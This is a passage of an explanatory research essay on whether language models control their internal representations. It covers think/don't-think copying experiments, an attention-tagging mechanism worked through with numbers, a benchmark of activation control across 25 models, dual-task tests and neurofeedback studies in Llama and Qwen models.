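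Fading would be better evidence of control if it depended on the consequences of mentioning the word. One prompt could end with "You may mention aquariums if you like", and another with "If you mention aquariums, the whole task fails", with the same prefilled sentence in both. Routine removal should weaken the word equally in the two cases. A model that suppresses the word to protect its answer should remove more of it when a mention would fail the task, while keeping it strong in the middle layers because it still has to think about aquariums. If the word weakened in the middle layers too, that would point to output preparation, since the model would have less reason to prepare a word it shouldn't say.

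## What mechanism could produce the effect?

Lindsey speculates that some attention heads copy a little of every earlier word into each new token, whatever the prompt asks for, and that the instruction or the promised reward changes how much of "aquariums" they copy. He was looking for the simplest explanation that would fit his results and did not test this one, but it is specific enough to work through with numbers.

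### How a tag could change the copying

When a head processes a token of the copied sentence, it compares that token's query, q, with the key kⱼ of each earlier token j:

score sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

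Each earlier token also has a value vector uⱼ, which holds the information the head can copy from that token. The head's output is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, and the model adds this to the residual stream.

Suppose a head can attend to 20 tokens and all have the same score. "Aquariums" then gets 5 per cent of the head's attention, which produces the low-rate copying that happens under any prompt.

Suppose the instruction causes an earlier layer to add a vector m, the tag, to the key of "aquariums". The score becomes q · (k + m) / √d, so it changes by q · m / √d. If d is 64 and q · m is 16, the score rises by 2. The opposite tag, −m, would lower it by 2.

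| Change to the score | Calculation | Attention to "aquariums" |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 7.39 / (7.39 + 19) | 28% |
| None | 1 / (1 + 19) | 5% |
| −2 | 0.135 / (0.135 + 19) | 0.7% |

The head copies 40 times as much of "aquariums" with one tag as with the other, although its parameters and the word's value are the same in both cases.

A tag affects only the heads whose queries match it, so it could attract the heads that carry topics forward without affecting those that copy the sentence. That would explain how the model can do both tasks at once. An early layer also has to write the tag before a later layer can read it. This fits the finding that the gap appears in the latter half of the layers, though many other mechanisms would fit that too.

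### Where the tag could be

Lindsey leaves open which tokens are tagged. He writes that the circuit might compute how attention-worthy "a given token or sentence" is, and in his example the tag is on the tokens of the upcoming sentence, not on "aquariums".

A tag on "aquariums" is a good explanation for the effect of direct commands, where "don't" comes before the word. It can't explain the incentive gap, because "rewarded" and "punished" come after the word and so can't change its key. If that gap comes from a tag on a key, the tag must be on a later token. The full stop after "rewarded" is one candidate, because it could hold information about both the topic and the outcome, and the model could attend to it while generating the reply.

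Tagging the copied sentence raises a different problem. Keys determine which tokens an attention head reads *from*, so a tag on "The old clock" would make later tokens read more from those words. This would spread the representation of aquariums along the sentence only if it was already present on the first few words. The gap should then be small at the first word and grow, which researchers could check in existing recordings.

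The instruction might also act on something other than the keys. It could change the queries, so that the sentence's tokens attend to the topic more or less strongly. It could change the value of "aquariums", so that heads attend to the word equally under both instructions but copy something different. Or heads could copy the same thing in both cases, and later layers could amplify or remove it. A measurement by Gurnee and colleagues in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives this last possibility some support. In much of the model's middle range, the layers that work on one token at a time amplified Jacobian-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

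### One circuit, two readings

In Lindsey's circuit, the 5 per cent is prompt priming, because it depends only on the word being in the prompt. The change from 5 per cent to 28 or 0.7 is sensitivity to the instruction. Priming and control are both correct descriptions of the same heads, because even the 28 per cent is information fetched from a word in the prompt, but the instruction determines how much the model fetches.

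The two sides would still disagree about whether the model sets the tag to serve its task or only in response to a familiar phrase, because the attention formula is the same in both cases.

The formula does show how "don't think" could switch a concept off in Gemma without pushing it below the level it has when the prompt doesn't mention it. Lowering an attention score shrinks the attention weight towards zero but never makes it negative.

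Claude's results look different, because just mentioning the word had nearly the same effect as an instruction to concentrate on it. The same circuit can produce that pattern if the heads attend heavily to the word by default. If the word starts with 60 per cent of their attention, adding 2 to its score raises that to 92 per cent, and subtracting 2 lowers it to 17 per cent. The instruction to concentrate would then add relatively little, while calling the word irrelevant could remove a lot. "Do not think about X" barely lowered the target in Claude, so it would have to leave the score almost unchanged.

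This flexibility is also a weakness, because the proposal can fit almost any set of results if we can freely choose the default attention and the tag for each phrase. Only measuring the attention itself would constrain the proposal.

### Does the effect depend on model size?

In the 14-model replication, the gap showed no clear trend with model size, even down to 270 million parameters. Kowalski and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with 25 models. Here are nine of them, with the rise over the no-instruction baseline at the layer where it was largest:

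| Model | Parameters (billions) | Rise under "think about" (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 122 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 397 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 14.0 |
| GLM 4.6V | 106 | 16.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 | 7.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 0.7 |

The two GPT-OSS models differ from the others far more than models of different sizes differ from each other. They write out some reasoning before the reply, so the copied sentence comes after text that the other models don't have, and this may account for part of the difference. Kowalski and colleagues suggest more generally that reasoning training may be why some newer models score lower. Claude is a partial exception to the lack of a trend with size. The target reached the top of the Jacobian lens more often in larger Claude models, but that comparison covers only three models.

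The replicators argue that the effect probably doesn't come from metacognition, meaning that a model represents and manages its own thinking, because it appears in models with under a billion parameters and is no stronger in much larger ones. If the effect required metacognition, one would expect it to be missing from the smallest models and to strengthen as models become more capable. The replicators suspect a simpler tagging mechanism.

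This is a good argument that the effect doesn't require metacognition, if we accept that a 270-million-parameter model has none. It is weaker for large models, which may produce the same gap in another way. Preferring one mechanism for models of all sizes is reasonable because it is simpler, but that preference isn't based on anything observed inside the larger models.

The argument also doesn't rule out control, because simple control needs very little capacity. In the worked example, adding one vector to one key can change a head's copying fortyfold. A small model that had learned to set this vector according to what the prompt asks for would be controlling its representation in a modest sense, without representing its own thoughts. The size results are therefore evidence against accounts that require the model to represent its own thoughts, but almost no evidence against accounts that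 require only simple control.

### When in training does it appear?

If models learned to hold a topic in mind as part of learning to be assistants, the effect should grow during the later stages of training, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

The Tulu 3 developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, which makes it possible to compare the stages. They started from a base version of Llama 3.1 and trained it on example replies, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks that have checkable answers. DPO uses pairs of replies to train the model to make the preferred one more likely. In the 14-model replication, DPO shrank the gap at both model sizes tested. People may prefer replies that stick to the subject, in which case DPO might weaken the attention heads that carry stray topics forward, but nobody has tested this.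 It's also unclear whether DPO generally shrinks the gap, because this evidence comes from only one family of models.

Kowalski and colleagues followed two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, from early training on. They measured six forms of control, including control of a representation's strength and timing, and combined them into a score from 0 to 1.

| Stage | Combined score |
|---|---|
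| Early pre-training | 0.09–0.23 |
| Base model | about 0.38 |
| Final model, 7B | about 0.42 |
| Final model, 32B | about 0.40 |

The researchers conclude that both pre-training and the later stages contribute, but the later stages' contribution is doubtful. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the final models run from 0.35 to 0.51 and from 0.36 to 0.46, so both include the base models' score. The trials also differ between stages, because the researchers discarded replies that miscopied the sentence. They kept 90 per cent of trials for the 7B model after training on example replies, but only 41 per cent after DPO.

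Most of the ability thus seems to be in place before a model is trained as an assistant. Lindsey suspects that the mechanism developed for requests to talk about a topic. This could happen before assistant training because ordinary text contains plenty of requests and descriptions of what people are thinking about. A model that predicts such text well has to keep track of which topics are likely to come up again.

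Training as an assistant may add something else. Gurnee and colleagues gave the base and final versions of a Claude model 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and told them to think or not to think about each one while copying a sentence. The concept reached the Jacobian lens's top five on nearly every trial, in both versions and under both instructions. But under "don't think", words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93 per cent of the final model's trials, compared with 17 per cent of the base model's, and "damn" appeared on 82 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. Neither appeared under "think" in either version.

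The researchers tentatively interpret this as a trace of metacognition, in which the model detects that it has failed to suppress the thought. If so, the final model would be monitoring its own state, which Lindsey's tagging circuit doesn't do. But they haven't shown that the failure causes these words to appear. Telling the model not to think about something may simply bring up the idea of failure, since people so often describe such attempts as hopeless. Suppression failed on nearly every trial, so the researchers had hardly any successes to compare with the failures.

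### What happens when researchers disable attention heads

To show that certain attention heads produce the effect, researchers have to change what those heads do and see whether the representation changes. In the closest work on forbidden words, *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues told a model not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured how likely the model was to write the word next. In the instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, they disabled each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in turn.

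Most attention heads made almost no difference. A few changed the forbidden word's score by as much as 4, which multiplies its odds by about 55. 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80 per cent of the "rebound", the increase in the word's probability after the ban. Heads in the first eight of the 32 layers tended to suppress the word. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers were around layers 12 to 17.

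The experiment by Mann and colleagues can't show that the amplifying heads are Lindsey's copying heads, or that the suppressing heads are the effect of a negative tag. They measured rebound against the word's probability after the longest stretches of intervening text. A word that has just appeared would probably become more likely and then fade even if nobody had forbidden it, so their rebound may be ordinary priming. Their other comparison uses a prompt without the ban, but that prompt apparently leaves out the word too, so it wouldn't rule out priming either.

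Disabling a head also shows that it matters, but not how. A suppressing head might lower the word's score after other heads have copied it. Mann and colleagues cite earlier work that found a head of this type in GPT-2 Small, a much older model. They also measured the probability that the model writes the word, whereas the puzzle in the copying test concerns a representation that may never affect the text.

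Gurnee and colleagues have better candidates for the copying heads. They searched Sonnet 4.5 for heads whose parameters pass Jacobian-lens directions from one token to another strongly and faithfully, so that "aquariums" would come out as "aquariums" rather than another word. They then set the outputs of the top 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random heads from those layers.

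On ordinary text, disabling these heads changed the lens's output much more than the model's. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86 per cent in the control. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent in the control. When the researchers implanted a concept in the prompt's activations, disabling these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported the concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling random heads did not reduce the rate.

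These heads evidently carry concepts from the prompt to the reply without having much direct effect on the text, as Lindsey's proposal requires. But in the published experiments, nobody disabled them while the model was following an instruction to think about aquariums. This would be easy for anyone with access to the model, and it would test the copying. It would not test the tagging, because a drop both when the model is told to think about aquariums and when the prompt only mentions them would not explain why the two cases differ. The heads that matter could also differ between a base model and its instruct version, as they did for priming in Ren and Wang's study.

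Nobody appears to have traced the circuit behind the think/don't-think gap in any model. The replicators say that confirming the tagging account would require analyzing attention, which they did not do.

### An experiment that could trace the circuit

The techniques needed for the copying test already exist. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) blocks attention from a reply to particular prompt tokens, in that case an empty block where a model would normally write its reasoning. It sets the attention scores for those tokens to the lowest possible number before the weights are calculated, so all the attention goes to the other tokens. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) overwrites the weights themselves, forcing selected heads to attend to one chosen token. It studies how models report the position of an implanted concept, but the same intervention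 would work in the copying test.

The prompts could be adapted from the two-word control proposed earlier by moving the choice to the front. One prompt would be "Think about the first of these words while you write the sentence: aquariums, trumpets", and the other would replace "first" with "second". If "first" and "second" are one token each, every later token has the same position in both prompts, so a researcher can move activations from one run to the other. Because the choice comes before the words, the model can tag "aquariums" as chosen or not chosen at that word's own position.

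The researcher would start by blocking all attention from the sentence to "aquariums". If the representation fell to the no-mention level, it must have come directly from that word. If much of it remained, the model must have been passing it through other tokens, and the researcher could block those too until it disappeared.

The next step would be to take one component at a time from the "first" run, where the model should think about aquariums, and insert it into the "second" run, where it should think about trumpets. The component that restores the aquarium representation shows how the instruction works:

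| Component inserted | What a restored representation would mean |
|---|---|
| Keys at "aquariums" | The instruction marks the word, as Lindsey proposes |
| Values at "aquariums" | Heads attend to the word equally but copy something different |
| Queries on the sentence's tokens | The sentence's tokens search for the word |
| Outputs of later non-attention layers on the sentence | The model amplifies the concept after copying it |

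Several components might each restore part of the effect. The researcher should choose attention heads by how much they attend to "aquariums", not by how much the insertion changes the result, because picking the most responsive heads would exaggerate the effect. Random heads from the same layers would provide a control.

If the keys turned out to matter, a final test could show whether the tag is general. Averaging the difference between the "first" and "second" keys over many words should leave only what the instruction adds:

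m = average over words of [k(word chosen) − k(word not chosen)]

The researcher would add the tag m to the key of "trumpets" in a prompt that only mentions trumpets in passing. If the model then represented trumpets as strongly as if it had been told to think about them, the tag would be enough to produce the effect.

The same vector could then be compared with the difference between "rewarded" and "punished" on the later tokens of the incentive prompts. If each wording had its own tag, that would suggest the model had learned separate responses to different phrases. If a single tag appeared under both commands and rewards, and reversed when thinking about the word would lose the model its reward, that would mean the model computes the tag from what the prompt makes worthwhile. This would be much closer to deliberate control, even though the heads would still be copying a word from the prompt.

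## Can a model adjust how strongly, when and what it represents?

The prompts "Think about bread at intensity 1 out of 4 while you write" and "Think about bread at intensity 4 out of 4 while you write" differ by one digit. Both mention bread once, in the same place, and neither contains "don't". If only the word's presence mattered, the model would represent bread equally strongly under both prompts while copying the sentence. An instruction to think about bread only at the end of the sentence is a similar test, because every token of the copy can attend to the same word in the prompt. A tag that only marks "bread" as worth attending to could not explain success on either test. The tag would have to vary in strength to explain the first, and take effect at only some points of the copy to explain the second.

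### Six tests on 25 models

Kowalski and colleagues built these instructions into a set of six tests, the Activation Controllability Benchmark, and ran it on 25 open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. They paired 50 everyday sentences with ten concepts, including bread, denim, volcanoes and dynasties. For each concept and layer, they calculated d′ over the 50 sentences. This is the change an instruction makes to the concept's average strength, divided by the standard deviation without the instruction. For the two basic instructions, "think about" and "do not think about", they averaged d′ over the ten concepts and reported the result at the layer where the effect was largest. Choosing the best layer slightly inflates every model's score, because some layer would score highest even if the differences between layers were random.

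| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the concept (d′) | 0.74 | 8.14 | 16.06 | 6.08 |
| Pushing it below its no-instruction level (d′) | −0.35 | 0.21 | 1.45 | 0.17 |
| Putting four intensities in order (rank correlation) | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Confining it to one part of the sentence (d′) | −0.22 | 3.24 | 6.77 | 3.44 |
| Raising it on the least affected type of word or punctuation (d′) | −0.54 | 1.31 | 4.03 | 1.78 |
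| Confining it to one layer (d′) | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In the median model, the instruction to "think about" a concept strengthens its representation by eight times its usual variation between sentences. The increase is smallest in the two GPT-OSS models, where part of it may come from choosing the best layer. Most models represent the concept at least somewhat more strongly on every type of token, but five, including both GPT-OSS models, show little or no increase on at least one type.

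### Suppression stops at the no-instruction level

An instruction such as "Do not think about bread" nearly always returns the concept to the level it has when the prompt gives no instruction and never names it, but no lower. Only Gemma 4 31B clearly pushes the concept below that level. It scores 1.45, and no other model scores above 0.56. Six models score slightly below zero, which means the concept stayed a little above that level at every layer.

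This is arguably all that the instruction asks for. Someone who copies a sentence about a crowded bus without a thought of bread has done as they were told. The benchmark, however, treats a return to the no-instruction level as a lack of control. To combine the six results, it first converts each of them to a value p:

p = ½ + ½ × (score / reference score)

The reference score is what the researchers count as full control on that test, and for the rank correlation it is 1. The combined score is

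S = 2 × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆)^(1/6) − 1

A model that returns the concept exactly to its no-instruction level gets a p of ½ for suppression, which means no control. Every model also gets about ½ for confining the concept to one layer. A model with perfect scores on the other four tests would therefore get a combined score of 0.59. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, reaches 0.54, so it is much closer to the practical maximum than its score suggests.

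The combined score is more useful for comparing models. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a forum post that preceded the paper, reports that the newest model scores lowest in five of the seven families. In the Gemma family, the score falls from 0.39 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.25 for Gemma 4 31B. The team doubts that newer models have less control, and suspects that they think in a form these measurements don't capture. Nobody has tested this, and the scores would also be lower if newer models just responded less to the instruction to "think about" something.

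### Four levels of intensity

For the graded instructions, Kowalski and colleagues rank the four measured strengths for each sentence and concept, then compare these ranks with the requested ones. With four levels, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (sum of the squared differences in rank) / 10

If a model represents bread more strongly at level 2 than at level 3 but the order is otherwise correct, the rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and ρ is 0.8. A random order gives a ρ of 0 on average and has a 1 in 24 chance of being completely correct.

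Eleven of the 25 models have an average correlation of at least 0.92. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B round to 1.00, so they almost never put two levels in the wrong order. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the steps, so a tiny but regular rise would score as well as a large one.

Prompt priming can't produce this order, because the word is equally present at all four levels. Instructed retrieval could produce it if training has taught models to attend more to whatever a prompt pairs with a high number. If a model were instead pursuing the goal of representing bread strongly, other requests for a stronger representation should also work. The benchmark includes one, "Think intensely about bread". Compared with "think about", it strengthened the concept's representation in GLM 4.7 Flash, had no reliable effect in Gemma 3 27B and weakened the representation in Mistral Small 3.1. The researchers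 suggest that models may represent adverbs such as "intensely" in idiosyncratic ways.

Gemma's result is especially hard to explain as the pursuit of a goal. Gemma puts the numbered levels in almost perfect order, so it can represent a concept more strongly, but it does not reliably do so when an adverb makes the request. It looks more like Gemma is responding to particular wordings.

None of the benchmark's prompts reverses the scale. A prompt such as "Think about bread at intensity 1, where 1 is the strongest and 4 the weakest" would show whether a model responds to what the number means or only to its size.

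### Timing

In the timed instructions, the researchers ask the model to think about the concept only at the beginning of the sentence, only once in the middle, or only at the end. A concept may be stronger in one part of the sentence anyway, so they subtract the difference between the same parts under an ordinary "think about" instruction. Suppose the concept is bread, and it scores 6 inside the requested part and 2 outside it under the timed instruction, but 5 and 4 under the ordinary one. The result is (6 − 2) − (5 − 4) = 3.

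On this measure, 22 of the 25 models score at least 1.89. The other three, Qwen 3.6 27B and the two GPT-OSS models, score close to zero. Models are best at placing the concept at the end of the sentence, with its strength rising steeply through the final third.

Output preparation is also hardest to rule out at the end of the sentence. A model could easily take "think about bread only at the end of the sentence" as a request to mention bread there, and models in the 14-model replication already tended to expect more text at that point. The benchmark also accepts slightly inexact copies, so a reply with "bread" added at the end could count as correct. The results for the beginning and the middle are weaker but less open to this objection. In Gemma 3 27B, the instructions for the beginning and the middle each strengthened the concept's representation in the requested part more than an ordinary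 "think about" instruction did.

Models do much worse with precise boundaries. When the prompt asked them to think about the concept only in the first half of the sentence, or only after the fourth word, they represented it more strongly inside that stretch but started or stopped far from the right point, some models too early and others too late. Asking them to think about the concept only on punctuation marks, or only on adjectives, had essentially no effect, and in some models the concept was slightly weaker on those tokens than elsewhere.

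No model could confine the concept to a layer named in the prompt either. This is weak evidence about control, because the residual stream carries what each layer adds to all later layers. The failure with punctuation is more informative. "Think about" has its strongest effect at punctuation by default, and a model has to represent when it is writing a comma, but it can't use that information to restrict the concept to commas.

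The successes with timing are still hard to explain as a reaction to a stock phrase, because the training data probably contains few instructions to think about dynasties once in the middle of a sentence and then stop. Instructed retrieval could explain this result only if the model's attention to "dynasties" depended on how much of the sentence it had already written. That is possible, since a model has to keep track of its place in a sentence to copy it.

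### Thinking about bread while factorising polynomials

Psychologists also distinguish controlled from automatic processes by adding a demanding second task. Controlled processing draws on a limited capacity, so the second task should impair it but have little effect on an automatic process.

Kowalski and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Gemma 3 27B, asking it to differentiate a polynomial and factorise the result while thinking about one of 30 concepts. The 800 problems had five levels of difficulty, and Gemma's accuracy fell from 96 per cent on the easiest to 11 per cent on the hardest. To exclude a general rise in how strongly Gemma represented all the concepts, the researchers subtracted the average rise for the 29 unnamed concepts from the rise for the named one.

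What remained fell by only about 0.03 d′ with each step in difficulty, and the 95 per cent interval, from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.01, includes zero. The decline was clear for 13 of the 30 concepts, while 2 showed a clear increase. Thinking about a concept also didn't make Gemma's answers less accurate.

Keeping bread in mind looks largely automatic by the psychologists' criterion, at least in this one model. This fits Anderson's distinction between preparing for a task and carrying it out, provided that only the preparation takes effort. However, a model performs the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the problem, so it may have spare capacity where a person would not.

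### Is the model only keeping a record of its task?

In the comments on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a reader suggested that the benchmark might instead be measuring the model's record of its instructions. To follow any of these instructions, a model has to keep track of what it was asked to do, perhaps by storing something like "auxiliary topic: bread; requested strength: 3; active at: the end". An instruction *not* to think about bread also needs a record, perhaps "avoid: bread", which could lie in quite a different direction from the ordinary representation of bread. The concept vector would then miss it, and a return to the no-instruction level would not show that the model had stopped representing bread.

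One of the benchmark's creators replied that storing such a record is within the spirit of what they want to measure. The reader thought calling this "control" was a stretch if different prompts merely lead to different representations of the task.

Whether the record is an alternative to control depends on what it does. If it leads the model to strengthen a separate representation of bread, it is part of how the model controls that representation, just as a heating system's stored setting of 20 degrees is part of how it controls a room's temperature. The record is an alternative only if nothing else changes and the bread vector scores higher simply because the record mentions bread. The benchmark would then be measuring the record rather than a representation the model controls.

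In the citrus trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently represented both the task and something that belongs to its content. The words "imagine" and "thinking" came up, which look like a bare record of the task. But Sonnet also represented "orange" and "lemon", whereas such a record would refer to the fruit only as "citrus fruits".

Another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* favours the reader's interpretation. The researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. Other prompts asked it to imagine present-tense sentences in the past tense, nouns as verbs and lower-case words in capitals, with 24 examples of each kind. The instruction typically raised the label, such as "python", by several standard deviations in the lens. The researchers also removed the lens directions from the activation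 and measured how closely the remainder resembled activations for genuine examples, such as real Python code. Genuine examples moved this measure by three to six standard deviations, but the instruction left it within about one of its usual value, so the model had added the label without changing how it represented the text.

Imagining that a visible text is different may be harder than thinking about something absent, so the result may not apply when a model is told to think about bread. Researchers could test this by removing the lens directions from the bread vector and repeating the benchmark with the remainder. If "think about bread" no longer had an effect, the instruction would be changing little more than a label.

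A prompt about someone else's thoughts would test the objection more directly: "Anna is thinking about bread at intensity 3 out of 4. Remember this, because I will ask you about it after you write the sentence." The model would have to store the same topic and number, but it would not be told to think about bread. If the strength of the bread representation followed Anna's number as closely as it follows the model's own, the benchmark would be measuring stored information. If it followed only the model's own number, stored information alone could not explain the difference.

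### Answers that are not in the prompt

Naming the category "citrus fruits" might be enough to bring up "orange", because the two are so closely associated. An arithmetic problem is a better test because the model has to work out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to focus on evaluating 3² − 2 while it copied the sentence about the crooked painting. At the token "ook", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", with "answer" and "equals" nearby. Neither "nine" nor "seven" appeared in the prompt or the reply.

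In a third task, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage as it read. At the end of a line with 40 characters, the lens's output changed from "lines" and "length" to "forty" and near misses such as 39, 41 and 43.

When arithmetic was the model's only silent task, the correct answer appeared in the lens's top five somewhere in the copied sentence on 95 per cent of trials. Counting is much less reliable, as the wide range of precision in Opus 4.5 shows.

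The word "seven" isn't in the prompt, so it can't prime the model. Attention copies only what earlier tokens hold, so a head that copies every prompt word forward would carry "3" and "2" but not "seven". Some part of the model has to calculate the answer before attention can copy it.

But the calculation may not be deliberate. Most adults who see "2 + 2" think of 4 whether or not they want to, and the model may react to a sum in the same way. In the arithmetic task, as in the citrus task, a mention alone worked nearly as well as an instruction to focus. If that mention included the sum but not its answer, as the wording of the other prompts suggests, Claude usually works out the answer without being asked.

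Models also routinely work out unstated facts when predicting text. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 first represents "spider" without being told to, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The "seven" in the copying task is unusual because the model doesn't need it for anything it writes.

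If the model works out the sum while reading the prompt, it can retrieve "seven" from the prompt's tokens later, just as it would retrieve a word. At "ook", "nine" appears in earlier layers than "seven", but this order doesn't show that the model does the calculation while copying. Attention in each layer reads the earlier tokens' representations at that same depth. If the prompt's own tokens went from "nine" to "seven" across the layers, heads that copied from them would reproduce the same sequence at "ook".

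The model may also be preparing to output the answer. An instruction to "evaluate 3² − 2" makes it likely that the model will have to give the answer later, even if the prompt currently allows only the sentence about the painting.

The strongest sign of control in these tasks is that Claude can also suppress its representation of an answer. When the sum was described as irrelevant to the task, the answer reached the top of the lens much less often than when the prompt only mentioned the sum. Claude therefore adjusts its representation of an answer that isn't stated in the prompt, although the prompt contains everything needed to work it out. Instructed retrieval could still explain this if the model attends less to a sum described as irrelevant.

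A running count would better exclude retrieval from the prompt. The prompt could give the sentence first and only then say "Count the words silently as you write them." The model would first read the sentence without an instruction to count, so the prompt's tokens would be unlikely to hold the running total in a form it could verbalise. If "three" appeared at the third word of the copy and "four" at the fourth, the model would probably be producing the numbers as it wrote.

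### The task decides which facts the model puts into words

Gurnee and colleagues also varied what a model needed to know about a text, without telling it to think about anything. Sonnet 4.5 read short passages with lines of roughly equal width. When it only had to continue a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When it had to give the length of a line, it correctly answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at 20 positions in the prompt. Sonnet must use the line width in both cases, but it represents the width as a number only when asked for the length.

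Grammatical terms follow the same pattern. The researchers used a passage that broke off just before an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The question doesn't contain the term and the passage was the same both times, so the task must have made the difference.

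Output preparation explains much of this, because the model is about to give the number or the term as its answer. It doesn't explain everything, because numbers appeared at even more positions in the first-letter task, where the model never had to write one. When the model needs a fact for a further step, it evidently represents that fact in words internally, for its own use. This is closer to goal-directed control than anything in the copying test, where thinking about aquariums doesn't help the model do anything else.

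### Two silent tasks at once

As another test for limited capacity, the same team then gave the model two silent tasks during a single copy. In one version it had to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals, and in the other it had to concentrate on citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2.

For each pair of tasks, the researchers took the tokens where one task's content was in the lens's top ten and checked how often the other task's content was there too. For comparison, they used prompts that gave each task alone to calculate how often this would happen if the tasks didn't affect each other.

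| Silent tasks | Both present at the same token | Expected if the tasks don't interact |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a sum | 9% | 29% |

A model can represent two concepts at once with little interference, but it mostly represents a concept and a sum at different points in the text. In one example, it represented the fruit at "ook" and the answer to the sum at the next word, "on". Doing both also weakened the sum more than the concept. The sum's answer reached the top five on 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the model had nothing else to do.

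Keeping a concept in mind thus barely interferes with Claude's other tasks, just as it barely interfered with Gemma's work on the polynomials, while silent calculation seems to need a capacity that other tasks can use up. Calculation is therefore the better candidate for a controlled process, but interference shows only that two processes compete for the same resource, and automatic processes can compete too. For example, when the word "red" is printed in blue, people read the word without meaning to, and this slows them in naming the ink colour.

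## Can a model shift its activations when the prompt does not name the target?

Claude can work out 3² − 2 while it copies a sentence because the prompt contains the expression. The prompt doesn't include the word "seven", but it still determines the target. A harder test uses a target that no token in the prompt names or hints at. Attention then has no information about the target to carry forward, so prompt priming can't explain a shift in activations toward it.

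To test this, a researcher has to find a way to ask for something without naming it. Neuroscientists do this with neurofeedback. They record a person's brain activity, show it as a number or a circle on a screen, and ask the person to make it larger, often without saying what it measures. People have learned to control single neurons this way. To do the same with a language model, a researcher chooses a direction in activation space, measures the model's activations along it, and reports the result in the conversation.

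### Matching a label

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, brought neurofeedback to language models. (The first author is Li Ji-An, and this is the study that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel had in mind when they objected that a model may be controlling only its text.) The prompt shows the model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, such as "Cheating on a test is wrong", each with a label of 0 or 1. It describes the label only as "the score of the activation of your brain". The researchers had computed it from the model's own activations:

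label = 1 if w · h̄ > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here h̄ is the average activation over the sentence's tokens, w is the chosen direction, and θ is the median, so about half the sentences get each label. After the examples, the prompt tells the model to imitate label 0 or label 1 in its next sentence.

At each of five layers, the researchers tried eight directions. One best separates moral from immoral sentences. The other seven were principal components, perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Activations vary a lot along the first component and very little along the 512th. Most components have no obvious meaning.

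In the "explicit" version of the test, the model writes the new sentence itself. In the "implicit" version, the researchers prefill a random sentence from the same collection, so the model can't succeed by choosing its words. They measured success by comparing the readings under "imitate label 1" and "imitate label 0" using Cohen's d, which is closely related to d′. They also swapped the two labels in half of the prompts, in case the digits themselves had an effect.

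Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families could shift their activations towards the requested label. The effect grew with the number of examples and was largest for the moral direction. With a prefilled sentence, the pattern was similar, but the effect was much smaller and was close to zero in early layers. As in Lindsey's newer Claude models, it fell sharply at the last layer.

The researchers also asked how well aimed these shifts were:

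precision = effect on the target direction / average effect on all the directions

In Llama 3.1 8B, precision was above 1 on average for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. Li and colleagues infer that the model can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, although each of its activation vectors has 4,096. They also report that a prompt targeting one of the later components usually moved it less than prompts targeting something else did, so the model wasn't steering those components.

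### What the examples give away

The prompt does not name morality as the target, but 256 labelled sentences make it easy to see. If the sentences marked 1 are about helping people and those marked 0 are about cheating them, a reader who wants a 1 will write something kind, and the kind words will produce the right activations without further effort. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) calls this the trivial mechanism.

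Prefilling the sentence removes the kind words but not the plan to write them. Aoki and colleagues object that traces of that plan could appear on the prefilled tokens, so the output-preparation account could still apply.

Instructed retrieval could also produce this result. Every prompt contains both kinds of sentence, so their presence alone can't explain why the two instructions have different effects. But "imitate label 1" could lead attention heads to copy more from the sentences marked 1, much as "think about aquariums" may lead them to copy more from "aquariums". A hundred-odd sentences about good behaviour are a better source to copy from than the single word "morality". To exclude retrieval, the prompt must therefore leave out both the concept word and anything else that carries the concept.

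The objection is weaker for the later principal components, because nobody could guess their meaning from the sentences. But the models also did worst on these components, as one would expect if most of their success came from understanding the examples. Li and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals any metacognitive ability beyond what ordinary learning from examples shows. They see its advantage as letting researchers specify exactly which internal process to test.

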